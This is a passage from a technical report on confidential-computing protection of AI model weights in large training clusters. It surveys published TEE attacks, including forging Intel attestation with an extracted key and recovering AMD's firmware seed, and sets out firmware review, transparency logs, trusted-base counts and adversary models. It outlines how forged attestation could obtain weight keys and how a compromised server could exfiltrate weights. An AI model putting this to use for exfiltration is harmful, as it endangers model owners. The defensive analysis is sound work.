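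Such matching works poorly on model weights, which have too many possible values, and better on signing keys. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated Intel server. Intel certifies this key for each processor, and it is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports.

#### Why one stolen key can vouch for other machines

A verifier never sees the machine. It sees a report and a chain of signatures, and the stolen key can produce both:

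1. The attacker extracts the Intel-certified key from a server that it owns.
2. It creates a new attestation key on any computer and signs it with the stolen key.
3. It writes a report with the measurement of the tenant's approved software and signs it with the new attestation key.
4. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel's root and accepts the report.
5. The key-release service sends the weights' key to a program with no protection at all.

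Chuang and colleagues also passed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential mode while running GPU work without protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and the forged evidence for the CVM hid the substitution. This did not involve extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA's signature was valid, but it did not reliably show where the tenant's data was going.

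In a training run, a verifier could limit the damage from a stolen key by requiring each member to have a different processor identity. One stolen key could then fill only one of 128 places, so an attacker could not use it to fake a whole cluster. With fully sharded training, however, a single fake member can still collect the weights.

The AMD results were narrower. Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting AMD's attestation key, which AMD's secure processor keeps out of main memory. They did recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, inside a CVM on a recent AMD processor. That processor has a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but not from a device on the memory bus.

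### The vendors' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack applies to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. It had declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for the two earlier attacks, saying that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and does not protect integrity.

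AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), which states that the company plans no mitigations. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about a method that makes two memory addresses refer to the same location.

Intel recommends an integrity mode for its 5th generation and Xeon 6 processors, which helps against the kind of memory aliasing Battering RAM uses. The mode leaves the encryption deterministic, so it should not stop the passive observation in TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine in current processors through a microcode update, so owners would have to wait for new hardware.

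These replies also weaken the promise about GPUs in NVIDIA's white paper, that a probe on the memory bus should reveal nothing. NVIDIA depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption to protect the CVM's memory, and both companies treat this kind of probe as out of scope. Each vendor may be describing its own product fairly, but a tenant who reads only NVIDIA's document would expect more protection than the combined system provides.

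### Proving who holds a processor

If the hardware cannot resist an interposer, the tenant needs to know who could attach one. The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats encrypted execution, evidence about software, and evidence about custody as three layers, of which only custody evidence covers who physically controls a machine and whether it is protected from tampering.

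*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a simple way to add this evidence. An organization reads the unique identifier of each processor it manages and signs a certificate containing that identifier. During attestation, the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the vendor's evidence. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home cannot use it to impersonate a server in the data center, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to a different processor.

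The organization can also withdraw its certificate from a compromised machine without waiting for the vendor. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Several other methods offer similar evidence:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD processors only; apparently not open to other organizations |
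| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds a TPM to the trusted base; about 300 to 550 ms to obtain the TPM's evidence |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |

None of them protects a tenant from an operator that attaches the interposer to its own servers. Sakurai explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot touch the endorsed machines. If the operator signs the certificate, the tenant learns nothing new, because it already knew that the operator has the processor, and it has to trust the operator's guards and technicians. A tenant with enough bargaining power could inspect the servers, seal them and sign the certificates itself, but it would then need a way to detect broken seals.

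### Forging AMD's evidence through software

AMD's version-dependent signing keys, which should expose a firmware rollback, come from a secret root seed in each processor. The boot code hashes the seed repeatedly to make a different secret for each firmware version. In simplified form, with the root seed as *s*₂₅₅ and a hash function *H*, the secrets are

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵢ).

Firmware version 10 receives *s*₁₀. An attacker who breaks that firmware can calculate *s*₉, *s*₈ and so on, but cannot reverse the hash to get *s*₁₂, and so cannot sign as version 12. The scheme depends on the root seed staying secret.

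Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw from 2021 to run their own code on the secure processor, then exploited the security fuses, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, they could forge reports for any firmware version.

The attack needs control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in flash memory. The team rewrote it through the server's BMC, without attaching anything to the hardware. On Milan, requiring a minimum firmware version therefore no longer ensures that the machine is running at least that version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on this generation, so a tenant can reduce the risk by refusing Milan processors.

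Another attack, Fabricked, exploits how AMD processors set up memory routing at boot. According to Tom's Hardware, it also requires no physical access, and it gives a malicious host full access to a CVM's memory and lets the host forge attestation reports.

AMD has fixed some related problems that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD, 2026) describes another way to run code on the secure processor, which AMD says requires physical access. It lists updates for Milan and later generations as an extra layer of defense. The bulletin credits Shen but probably concerns a different flaw, because AMD released the Milan update a month before Shen and Qin reported their first attack.

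A tenant who checks only version numbers could fail to notice that a machine lacks that update. AMD notes that the Milan package did not change the boot loader's version number, and lists a separate platform information bit for the fix.

### Remedies for closed firmware

Better attestation can help tenants identify more reliably which firmware is running. But they can judge whether that firmware deserves trust only if someone other than the vendor has examined it and they know their machines run the examined code. Four remedies address parts of this problem.

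#### Source escrow

In source escrow, the vendor deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Companies mainly use this so they can maintain software after its supplier disappears. Escrow gives a tenant almost no evidence during a training run, because nobody reads the code until something has gone wrong.

The deposited source code may also differ from the released firmware. To rule this out, the escrow agent would have to compile the source and compare the result with the release. An agreement that let the tenant's experts read the code at the agent's office would be much more useful, but it would amount to an independent review.

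#### Independent review under S.A.F.E.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) program in 2023. *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* covers updatable firmware in devices such as processors, GPUs, network controllers and storage devices. The vendor chooses an approved reviewer, and they agree on the scope of the review. The reviewer examines the firmware, the vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer checks the fixes before issuing a final report.

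NCC Group, one of the reviewers, says that each assessment begins with a threat model and stresses that firmware does not receive a pass or fail result. A published assessment shows that the reviewer followed the common method, so a tenant would be wrong to treat the program's name as approval of the firmware.

IOActive (2026), another reviewer, explains that the public gets a short, digitally signed report, while the full report remains confidential. The most demanding review scope covers resistance to physical attack and ideally includes the hardware design code of components such as the root of trust. Even a thorough review with a narrower scope could leave an attack like TEE.fail unexamined.

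The vendor chooses the reviewer and the scope, which creates an incentive problem, though a large cloud customer can also request a review. The program originally gave vendors little guidance on what to build. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion standard, released in January 2026, that sets security requirements for particular kinds of device. Common requirements should make it easier for tenants to compare reviews.

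A review helps a tenant only if the report identifies the exact binary and that binary is still in use. Reviewers therefore have to examine each update, and NCC Group describes follow-up reviews for this purpose.

#### Which firmware outsiders have examined

Google has done the best-known reviews of processor firmware. They include the TDX reviews and a 2022 review of AMD's secure processor that Gu and colleagues cite. The reviews led to fixes, which is good evidence that they were worth doing, but the later attacks on AMD show that even a capable team does not find everything.

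Gu and colleagues studied the H100 without its firmware's source code. It is unclear which versions of NVIDIA's GPU firmware, if any, a reviewer has examined under S.A.F.E. A tenant could ask NVIDIA for the short reports on the firmware of the FSP, the GSP, SEC2, and the ConnectX and BlueField cards, and compare the versions they list with those in its attestation reports.

#### Reproducible builds

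A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary. A tenant can then build the binary, hash it and compare the result with the attestation report, without relying on the vendor's reference value. Compiled files often contain dates or other incidental differences, which developers have to remove first. They also have to leave out the vendor's signature, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

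This would work well for open code such as the TDX module. With closed firmware, only people with access to the source can repeat the build. NVIDIA could let an approved reviewer repeat it and sign the resulting hash, which would connect the review to the firmware on the tenant's GPUs.

Reproducible builds do not reveal flaws already in the source. They also leave the compiler in the trusted base, since a compromised compiler would insert the same back door on every computer. Using independently built compilers makes such a back door harder to hide.

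#### Public logs of released binaries

A transparency log is a public list that lets a vendor add entries but not quietly remove them. The vendor would record the hash of every firmware release, and the tenant's verifier would reject any firmware without an entry. Apple already publishes such a log for its private AI servers.

The hashes in the log form a tree in which each parent is the hash of its two children. Proving that an entry is in a tree of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. Independent witnesses sign the hash at the top so that the log's operator can't show a tenant a different version from the one everyone else sees.

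The log is meant to counter the threat that NVIDIA, under legal pressure or because of a dishonest employee, signs special firmware and a matching reference file for one customer's GPUs. Current attestation would accept both. The log would require NVIDIA to publish the special firmware's hash, so researchers and other customers could ask what it was for. It would not expose a back door in the standard release, and it helps only if someone checks it for unexplained hashes.

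Logging hashes requires no disclosure of source code and no change to the GPU, so NVIDIA could probably do this sooner than reproducible builds. Tenants could then ask reviewers to add signed statements about the releases they examined, and the key-release service could require both a log entry and a reviewer's statement before sending any key.

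## Counting the trusted base at four scales

Requiring a log entry and a reviewer's statement for every firmware image is practical only if there are reasonably few images. An image is the file that a vendor builds, signs and installs on every device of the same model. From one GPU to a cluster of 100,000, the number of distinct images grows from about 6 to about 40, while the number of devices running them grows from 2 to about 600,000. Reviewers could therefore cover most of a cluster's firmware by reading a few dozen programs, but nobody can inspect 600,000 devices for tampering as carefully.

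### The inventory

NVIDIA publishes device counts and firmware lists for its systems, but no single list is complete, so most of these totals are estimates.

| | One GPU | Eight-GPU server | 72-GPU rack | About 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | H100 with one CVM | DGX H100 | GB300 NVL72 | 1,389 GB300 racks |
| Devices | 2 | 45 (estimate) | 430 (estimate) | 600,000 (estimate) |
| Distinct firmware images | 6 (estimate) | 25 (estimate) | 30 (estimate) | 40 or more (estimate) |
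| Vendors that may sign code | 2 or 3 | Up to 10 | About 5 (estimate) | More than 10 (estimate) |
| Devices the tenant can verify | 2 | 14 | None | None |

The device counts cover processors, GPUs, switch chips, network cards, management controllers, power supplies and drives. They leave out small support chips, such as roots of trust and programmable logic, because NVIDIA rarely publishes how many there are. The image counts include those chips' firmware.

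**One GPU.** The six images are the firmware of the external root of trust, the contents of the GPU's flash memory, the two images that NVIDIA's driver sends to the GPU, the processor's microcode, and either Intel's TDX module or the firmware of AMD's secure processor. Intel has a few other authenticated modules, so the number is slightly higher on an Intel server.

**Eight-GPU server.** NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* has 26 entries, which amount to about 20 firmware images on any one server. One entry is an identity record, two root-of-trust entries have the same version number, and several are alternatives, since the power supplies come from Delta or LiteOn and the drives from Samsung, Micron or Kioxia. The guide omits the ConnectX network cards, the GPU firmware that the driver loads and the processor's own code, which bring the total to about 25.

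The guide lists eight suppliers besides NVIDIA, plus a security chip from an unnamed maker. It does not specify who signs each image, so ten is an upper limit on the number of signing vendors. The Blackwell generation is about as complicated. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has at least 20 entries, including those for ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 cards.

**Rack.** According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, 36 Grace processors, 18 NVSwitch chips, 72 ConnectX-8 cards and 18 BlueField-3 DPUs. It also has 48 power supplies in eight shelves, two management switches and five drives in each of its 18 compute trays. With one controller per shelf and about 63 other management controllers, the total is about 427 devices.

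NVIDIA's own documents differ on the number of drives per tray. *Appendix B* gives nine, which would add 72 devices to the total. The total also depends on what counts as a device. The 1,296 chips that NVIDIA advertises in a Vera Rubin rack, for example, include the GPUs' memory.

NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* has 23 firmware entries for release 1.0.6: ten for the compute trays, nine for the switch trays and four for the power shelves. Four of the 23 are the same version of the root-of-trust firmware, and a rack with a single brand of power shelf needs only two of the four power-shelf entries, which leaves 18 images. NVOS, the switches' operating system, is a single entry, but NVIDIA (2025) gives separate version numbers for its parts, including the fabric manager and the subnet manager. The list also omits drive firmware, which technicians install separately under the procedure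 in Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*. These and a few similar additions bring the total to about 30.

The rack probably has fewer outside vendors than the eight-GPU server because NVIDIA makes the rack's processors as well as its GPUs, switches and network cards. The tenant therefore has fewer companies to evaluate but depends more on NVIDIA.

**Cluster.** A cluster of 1,389 racks has 100,008 GPUs and about 593,000 devices, plus a few thousand switches in the network between racks. NVIDIA's appendix specifies 44 switches to carry gradients among 576 GPUs in eight racks, while NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* uses 12 for 576 GPUs in eight-GPU servers. At those ratios, 100,000 GPUs would need between 2,100 and 7,600 switches, although a larger network may need another layer of them.

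Storage and management equipment add more vendors. NVIDIA's *Major Components*, a parts list for a 256-server cluster, includes 32 DDN storage units. Cisco offers a design that connects Supermicro's version of the GB300 rack through Cisco switches, so an operator can add vendors without changing the GPUs.

These counts exclude ordinary software. NVIDIA's bill of materials for managing GB200 racks lists more than 20 such packages, including Slurm, Kubernetes and monitoring tools. Each is in the trusted base if it runs inside the CVMs or if the CVMs execute its commands.

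### What the tenant can verify

On a Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode, the tenant can verify 14 of about 45 devices: two processors, eight GPUs and four switches. On an eight-GPU Blackwell server, the tenant can verify only ten, because the operator controls the switches and, as Yin and Wang found, the tenant's evidence does not cover the switches' routing.

The count for the GB300 rack is zero because Grace processors cannot run a CVM. A Vera Rubin rack has as many GPUs and processors as the GB300 rack, so the count could rise to 108 per rack, or about 150,000 in a cluster. Network cards and switches would increase the count further if NVIDIA's attestation covers them.

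The firmware packages for the GB300 suggest how far such attestation could extend. NVIDIA ships many of them with a CoRIM, a signed file of reference values in a standard format. The release notes list CoRIMs for the GPU board's firmware, the compute tray's BMC, the ConnectX-8 cards, NVOS, and the switch tray's BMC and BIOS, but none for the programmable logic on the switch trays.

A CoRIM gives the tenant only the expected hash, and a device still has to sign the actual one. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware*, each switch tray in the GB200 rack uses its BMC for attestation, so the switch's evidence would pass through a controller that the operator runs.

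### Which devices can break which property

Most of the 427 devices in a rack can stop a training run, but far fewer can leak the model. The next table sorts them for a rack that has the GB300's layout and uses processors that can run CVMs. It assumes the tenant encrypts the drives and protects its checkpoints from rollback.

| Devices | Number | If GPUs and CVMs encrypt all traffic first | If network cards and switches handle plaintext |
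|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs and processors | 108 | All three properties | All three |
| NVSwitch chips | 18 | Availability | All three |
| ConnectX-8 cards | 72 | Availability | All three |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 18 | Availability | All three |
| Management controllers | 63 | Availability, and the others if voltage or rollback attacks work | The same |
| Power shelves and supplies | 56 | Availability | Availability |
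| Drives and management switches | 92 | Availability | Availability |

Encrypting all traffic at the endpoints cuts the number of devices in the trusted base for confidentiality from 216 to 108. In the cluster, it removes about 150,000 devices. Vendors don't have to publish any source code, but the GPUs and processors must encrypt the traffic fast enough.

It is less clear whether the management controllers belong in the trusted base. If an operator could use them to defeat a GPU's or processor's protections, they would add 63 devices to either total, and about 87,500 in the cluster. Hardware limits on voltage and firmware rollback would therefore shrink the base by more than half as much as encrypting all the traffic would.

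Newer racks can also increase the number of components that must be trusted. According to NVIDIA, Vera Rubin's switch trays hold four NVLink chips each, so a rack has 36, compared with 18 in a GB300 rack. If the switches handle plaintext, each additional chip is another place where an attacker could copy weights.

### Flawed images and tampered devices

A flaw in a firmware image affects every device that runs it, and the vendor can repair them all with one update. Tampering affects particular devices, for example when someone attaches an interposer to one server or replaces a network card during shipping. An update may not fix the tampering, and a review of the official firmware would not find it.

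A little probability shows how each risk grows. Let *p* be the chance that an image has a flaw that an attacker can exploit during the run. If flaws occur independently, the chance that all *k* images are sound is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one flawed image is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *N* devices that each have a chance *q* of tampering, the chance that an attacker has tampered with at least one is

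1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

The following table assumes that *p* is 1% and *q* is 1 in 100,000, and counts only the GPUs as devices.

| Scale | Images | At least one flawed image | GPUs | At least one tampered GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 6 | 5.9% | 1 | 0.001% |
| Eight-GPU server | 25 | 22% | 8 | 0.008% |
| Rack | 30 | 26% | 72 | 0.07% |
| Cluster | 40 | 33% | 100,000 | 63% |

Most of the increase in firmware risk comes from moving from one GPU to one server. Under these assumptions, the risk of tampering is negligible for a server, but tampering is more likely than not somewhere in the cluster. With all 600,000 devices included, the chance that at least one has been tampered with exceeds 99%.

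Nobody has measured either input, so both are illustrative, and the comparison between the scales is more useful than the percentages. A 1% chance of a flaw per image may be optimistic, given how often researchers have found serious flaws in BMCs, network cards and processor firmware. At 10%, the chance of at least one flaw would be 47% for 6 images and 99% for 40. If the chance of tampering were 1 in a million, the cluster's risk would fall from 63% to about 10%.

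Only some flaws expose the weights. If the GPUs and CVMs encrypt all their traffic, and the management controllers cannot break into them, a cluster's confidentiality depends on roughly the same six images as a single GPU's. The firmware risk to confidentiality then stays at 5.9% however many identical machines the tenant adds, but the risk of tampering still grows.

#### Why the images are not independent

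The formula for flawed images treats each image as a separate program, but many of them share code. In the GB300 rack, the same version of the root-of-trust firmware guards the BMC and the GPU board's controller in the compute tray, and two components in the switch tray. The version numbers of the rack's ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 firmware differ only in the first part (40.47.2526 and 32.47.2526), as they do for NVIDIA's earlier cards.

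Different products also seem to share code. The NVSwitch firmware on the eight-GPU B300 board is version 35.2014.4784, and a component of the GB300 rack's switch software is version 35.2014.4712. A newer NVIDIA software list gives the same switch, network card and DPU firmware for the GB200 and the GB300. A tenant that moves from one to the other to escape a flaw could still be exposed to it.

Shared code makes a flaw less likely but more damaging. Suppose 40 images each have a 1% chance of a flaw. On average, 0.4 of them are flawed, whether or not they share code. If the flaws are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one image is flawed, and usually only one or two are. If all 40 come from the same code and share every flaw, the chance is 1%, but then all 40 are flawed. A stolen signing key could also make images fail together, even if they had no code in common.

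An attacker can also tamper with GPUs in groups. Suppose the 100,000 GPUs arrive in 1,000 shipments of 100, and an attacker who reaches a shipment alters every GPU in it. If each shipment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of tampering, the average number of altered GPUs is still one, but the chance of any tampering falls from 63% to 1%. A tenant who inspects a few GPUs from every shipment would have a good chance of catching this attack, but would probably miss a single altered GPU.

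#### Updates add more images

The inventory describes a cluster at one moment, but a long training run spans many firmware releases. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 of the GB300 package in October 2025, version 1.0.1 in December and version 1.0.6 later. Nine entries changed in version 1.0.1, and six changed between that version and 1.0.6, the next one listed, so the 20 distinct images in the original list became 35 over the three releases. The new versions presumably share most of their code with the old ones, so the risk does not rise in proportion, but a reviewer would still have to examine 15 changes.

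In one of those changes, the compute tray's BIOS went from version 2.05.13 in release 1.0.1 to version 2.05.06_alt in release 1.0.6. A verifier that required at least 2.05.13 would reject the newer release. NVIDIA's list does not explain the lower number, so a tenant should approve exact hashes rather than assume that higher numbers are newer.

Old and new images also run side by side during an update. Updating a DGX H100 takes about 80 minutes, even with several parts updated in parallel, so an operator that updates 1% of its servers at a time would need at least five and a half days. On Lenovo's rack, technicians have to update each of the four ConnectX-8 ports in a compute tray individually, which means about 100,000 updates in the cluster. If 0.1% of them failed unnoticed, 100 ports would keep the old firmware.

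### How much one compromised server exposes

If a cluster is large enough that some server is probably compromised, the tenant needs to know how much of the model that server can access. This depends on how the training software divides the model.

A trillion-parameter model trained on 128 servers with eight GPUs each would have 2 TB of weights at 16 bits per parameter. Training needs several times as much memory for gradients and optimizer state, but a thief needs only the weights to run the model.

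**Fully sharded data parallelism** stores 1/128 of the weights on each server, or about 7.8 billion parameters. Every server still has to run every layer on its own share of the training data, so it receives the missing parts of each layer just before using it and discards them afterward. If the model has 100 equal layers, about 20 GB of weights pass through each server at a time. An attacker who controls one server can collect the whole model in a single training step by saving each layer before the software discards it.

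The four data drives in a GB200 compute tray hold about 15 TB, enough to store the 2 TB copy seven times. A BlueField-3's management port carries only 1 gigabit per second, but it could still send the copy out of the building in about four and a half hours. A tenant who watches only the fast network connections could miss the transfer.

**Pipeline parallelism** assigns consecutive layers to different groups of GPUs, called stages. With 16 stages that each fit in one server, a server holds a sixteenth of the model and never receives the rest. It receives intermediate results from the previous stage, runs its own layers and passes the results on. The 128 servers form eight copies of the pipeline, and only servers running the same stage exchange gradients for its weights.

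Tensor parallelism divides the weights within each layer, and tenants often combine it with a pipeline. If each of the 16 stages spans two servers, a server holds only half the weights of each layer in its stage.

| How the tenant divides the model | Share that one server can see | Parameters | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sharded across all servers | All | 1 trillion | 2 TB |
| 16 pipeline stages, one server per stage | 1/16 | 62.5 billion | 125 GB |
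| 16 pipeline stages, two servers per stage with tensor parallelism | 1/32 | 31.25 billion | 62.5 GB |

A thief who stole a sixteenth of the layers could not run the model, but could learn parts of its architecture. The server with the first stage usually also has access to the training text, and the server with the last stage has access to the predictions.

A thief who controlled 16 of the 128 servers, chosen at random, would see about two-thirds of the model on average, because some of those servers would hold the same stage. A thief who controlled one server for each stage would see the whole model. The operator can influence which servers hold which stages, so it could see more of the model with 16 servers than a thief whose servers were chosen at random.

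#### Splitting helps against tampering but not against shared flaws

Suppose the 100,000-GPU cluster consists of 12,500 eight-GPU servers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of compromise. The chance that at least one is compromised is about 12%. With fully sharded training, that is also the chance that an attacker gets the entire model.

With 16 pipeline stages, each stage runs on about 781 servers, and an attacker needs a compromised server in every stage. The chance that any one stage contains a compromised server is about 0.8%. If compromises are independent, the chance that all 16 stages do is 0.008¹⁶, which is practically zero.

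Dividing the model protects against a few bad servers, but a flaw in the GPU's firmware would remove that protection. All 12,500 servers run the same firmware image, so an attacker who can exploit the flaw remotely can reach every stage. The tenant therefore still needs to review that firmware.

Replacing failed servers can weaken the protection as well. If the scheduler gave servers random stages after each interruption, one compromised server would eventually see all 16. On average, this would take

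16 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16) ≈ 54

assignments. With an interruption every three hours, as in Meta's Llama 3 run, that is about a week. The stolen stages would come from different points in training, so they might not work together early on, but near the end the weights change slowly and the mixture might be usable. The tenant's coordinator should therefore keep each server in the same stage and not let the operator reassign it.

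Checkpoints need the same division. If one key decrypts the whole checkpoint, a server that receives the key to reload its own stage can read all 16 stages. A separate key for each stage would prevent this, as long as the key-release service gives each server only the key for its stage.

Pipeline stages are idle for part of each step, because later stages wait for the first results and earlier stages finish before the last ones. In a simple schedule with *s* stages and *m* small batches per step, the idle share is (*s* − 1)/(*m* + *s* − 1). With 16 stages, it is 19% for 64 batches and about 10% for 128. Better schedules reduce the idle share further. A tenant who would otherwise use full sharding would have to decide whether the secrecy is worth the lost computing time.

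None of these methods limits damage to integrity in the same way. A hostile server in one stage can pass false results to the next stage and false gradients to the previous one, so it can affect the training of the whole model even though it has access to only a sixteenth of it.

### What lines of code measure

Security engineers often compare trusted bases by lines of source code, because more code usually contains more mistakes and is harder to analyze as completely as Anderson required.

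The formally verified version of seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years. The open part of NVIDIA's kernel driver has on the order of a million lines, and the Linux source passed 40 million in 2025, which is more than 4,000 times the size of seL4. At the rate of the seL4 proof, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years, although modern tools could reduce this considerably.

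These totals overstate what a CVM runs. More than half of the Linux source is drivers, and most of them support hardware that a training server does not have. A tenant can build a kernel without those unneeded drivers. NVIDIA's driver also supports many GPU models and contains a large amount of generated code. The useful count covers only code that the CVM loads and an attacker can reach, but it is harder to measure than the size of a source directory.

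Closed firmware has no public line count. Leaving it out makes comparisons misleading, because a device with closed firmware then appears to add nothing to the trusted base. A vendor could reduce the count by moving code from an open driver into a closed processor on the GPU, which would make the system harder to inspect.

File sizes are a rough substitute for line counts. In NVIDIA's NVOS user manual, the update files for a rack's switch tray are about 65 MB for the BMC, 17 MB for the BIOS, 11 MB for a programmable chip and 225 KB for the root of trust. These sizes suggest that the BMC has the most to review, since its file contains an entire operating system. But megabytes can't be converted into lines of code at a fixed ratio, because files can be compressed and can include data as well as programs, and the programmable chip's file describes circuits.

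Size is also a poor measure of how much harm a component could do. The BMC's file is nearly 300 times the size of the root of trust's, yet the root of trust controls whether the BMC's firmware may run. The root of trust's small size also makes it easier to review thoroughly. If NVIDIA opened only one of the four files to outside reviewers, the 225 KB root-of-trust file would probably give tenants the most assurance for the least work.

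## Which isolation claims survive

How well a confidential cluster protects model weights from its operator can depend on which of the operator's employees is attacking, because a technician who can open a server has options that an employee with only software access lacks. Chip vendors and cloud companies often summarize the protection in a single claim, such as "the operator cannot see the weights". The table applies this claim to six adversaries. It assumes that the tenant uses CVMs and confidential GPUs, requires current firmware, and encrypts all traffic before it reaches a switch or network card.

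| Adversary | What must hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | The barriers between customers in the processor, GPU and network card, and the operator's settings | Good, especially if the tenants share no server |
| Remote attacker who controls the host | Processor and GPU firmware, and the software in the CVM | Fair: researchers have tested it heavily and keep finding flaws |
| Administrator | The same, plus limits on the BMC, rollback protection and the key-release policy | Mixed |
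| Person with physical access | Memory encryption, locks and guards | Poor: published attacks work |
| Hardware vendor, or a state that can compel one | The vendor's own conduct | Attestation provides none |
| Laboratory that owns the cluster and the workload | The laboratory's internal controls | Depends on audits |

### Other tenants and remote attackers

Another tenant can run programs in the same data center but cannot change the settings of the server running the training job. Gu and colleagues list several kinds of attack on NVIDIA GPUs, including leaks through caches, code injection, and weaknesses in the feature that divides one GPU among customers. These attacks typically require the attacker and victim to share direct access to a GPU. A frontier training job uses whole GPUs and usually whole servers, so other tenants have few opportunities for such attacks.

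A customer who rents a whole server may receive one that the previous customer tampered with. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out bare-metal machines, runs the DPUs in a mode that makes them inaccessible from the customer's operating system, so a customer cannot easily leave altered DPU software behind for the next one. The operator and the next customer both want to prevent such tampering, so the customer can reasonably rely on the operator's settings for this protection.

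CVMs were designed to stop a remote attacker who has taken over the host. Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX, all from 2022 or later. Each flaw weakened the isolation claim until the vendor released a fix and operators installed it. The claim is therefore reasonable for a tenant who insists on recent firmware and faces an attacker who knows only published flaws, but an attacker who has found a new one may still get in.

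The host can also learn about a CVM without breaking its encryption, by watching how it uses memory. *SNPeek*, a framework presented at the NDSS security conference, automatically collects traces of the memory pages, cache and encrypted memory blocks that a program in an SEV-SNP CVM uses. The researchers applied it to privacy software, including code from the messaging service Signal.

Such traces probably reveal little about the weights, because training runs its largest calculations on the GPU, and these mostly access memory in the same order whatever the values are. Code in the CVM that handles encryption keys or training text may access memory in an order that depends more on the data. That code needs the most protection against this kind of observation, because a leaked key would be worse than leaked memory patterns.

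### Administrators and physical access

An administrator can do everything a remote attacker can, and also has legitimate control of the BMC, the fabric manager and often the scheduler. The administrator can therefore offer the tenant a vulnerable replacement server without hacking anything, or attempt a voltage attack like PMFault, which researchers demonstrated on an older server.

NVIDIA describes its Confidential Bare Metal mode as keeping the infrastructure provider "outside the trusted boundary", but a tenant should ask what that boundary includes. In its ordinary bare-metal service, Lambda still operates the BMC, which it uses to monitor the hardware and control the boot sequence. If a provider did the same in NVIDIA's mode, its administrators would keep the BMC's powers, and the laboratory's protection from them would depend on hardware limits on voltage and on the use of old firmware.

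TEE.fail showed that the isolation claim fails on many current Intel servers against a skilled attacker with physical access. The GPU's memory is much harder to probe, but an attacker who uses forged attestation to get the weights' decryption key doesn't need to probe it.

The amount of access matters too. A repair technician who spends ten minutes with a server in front of a camera is a weaker adversary than an operator that owns the building and can practice on spare machines. Locks, seals, cameras and a rule against working alone would help against the technician but would not stop the operator, which employs the guards. A tenant that distrusts the operating company itself would need its own guards or a different building.

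### Vendors and the states that can compel them

No form of attestation can protect the weights from the company that built the hardware. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of a Google service by the security firm NCC Group, explains that an AI chip has to work on plaintext, so its designers could always add a hidden way to send that plaintext out.

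The reviewers consider two theoretical ways around this. Fully homomorphic encryption performs calculations on data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation divides the work among several providers so that no single one sees the real data. Both can handle simple tasks, such as generating a digital signature, but the reviewers estimate that a modern AI inference task takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. A frontier training run would be even less practical.

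NVIDIA nevertheless wrote of its work with Apple that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. This may be true in normal operation, when the builders have no tool for reading the data, but they could gain access because NVIDIA can sign new firmware for its own GPUs.

A government could order a vendor to sign altered firmware for one customer or to hand over a key. InfoQ (2025) reports this objection from an anonymous commenter. The source carries no authority, but the reasoning is sound. A public log of firmware releases would make altered firmware harder to hide.

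Requiring approval from two independent vendors would also make the attack harder, since the government would have to compel both. But NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and Apple are all American, so a tenant worried about the US government gains little by combining two of them.

### A laboratory that owns the cluster

When a laboratory trains its own model in its own data center, the claim that "the operator cannot see the weights" is false if "operator" means the laboratory as a whole. The laboratory decides which software may decrypt the weights, so it could approve a program that copies them. Attestation would still succeed, because the approved program would be the one running.

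The claim can still be useful if "operator" means an individual employee. A laboratory could arrange its systems so that no single engineer or administrator can export the model. This protection depends on components that include the build system, the list of approved software hashes and the key-release policy. Anyone who can single-handedly change all three can defeat it without a firmware exploit. Evidence for this isolation comes more from audits and staff procedures than from NVIDIA's certificates.

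A confidential inference system can protect users' data, the model's weights or both, according to a white paper that Anthropic hosts. A laboratory that serves its own model has little reason to hide the weights from itself, but it may want to assure customers that its staff cannot read their prompts. Because the laboratory is the adversary in that case, customers would need someone outside it to check the approved software.

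### Is the claim still worth making?

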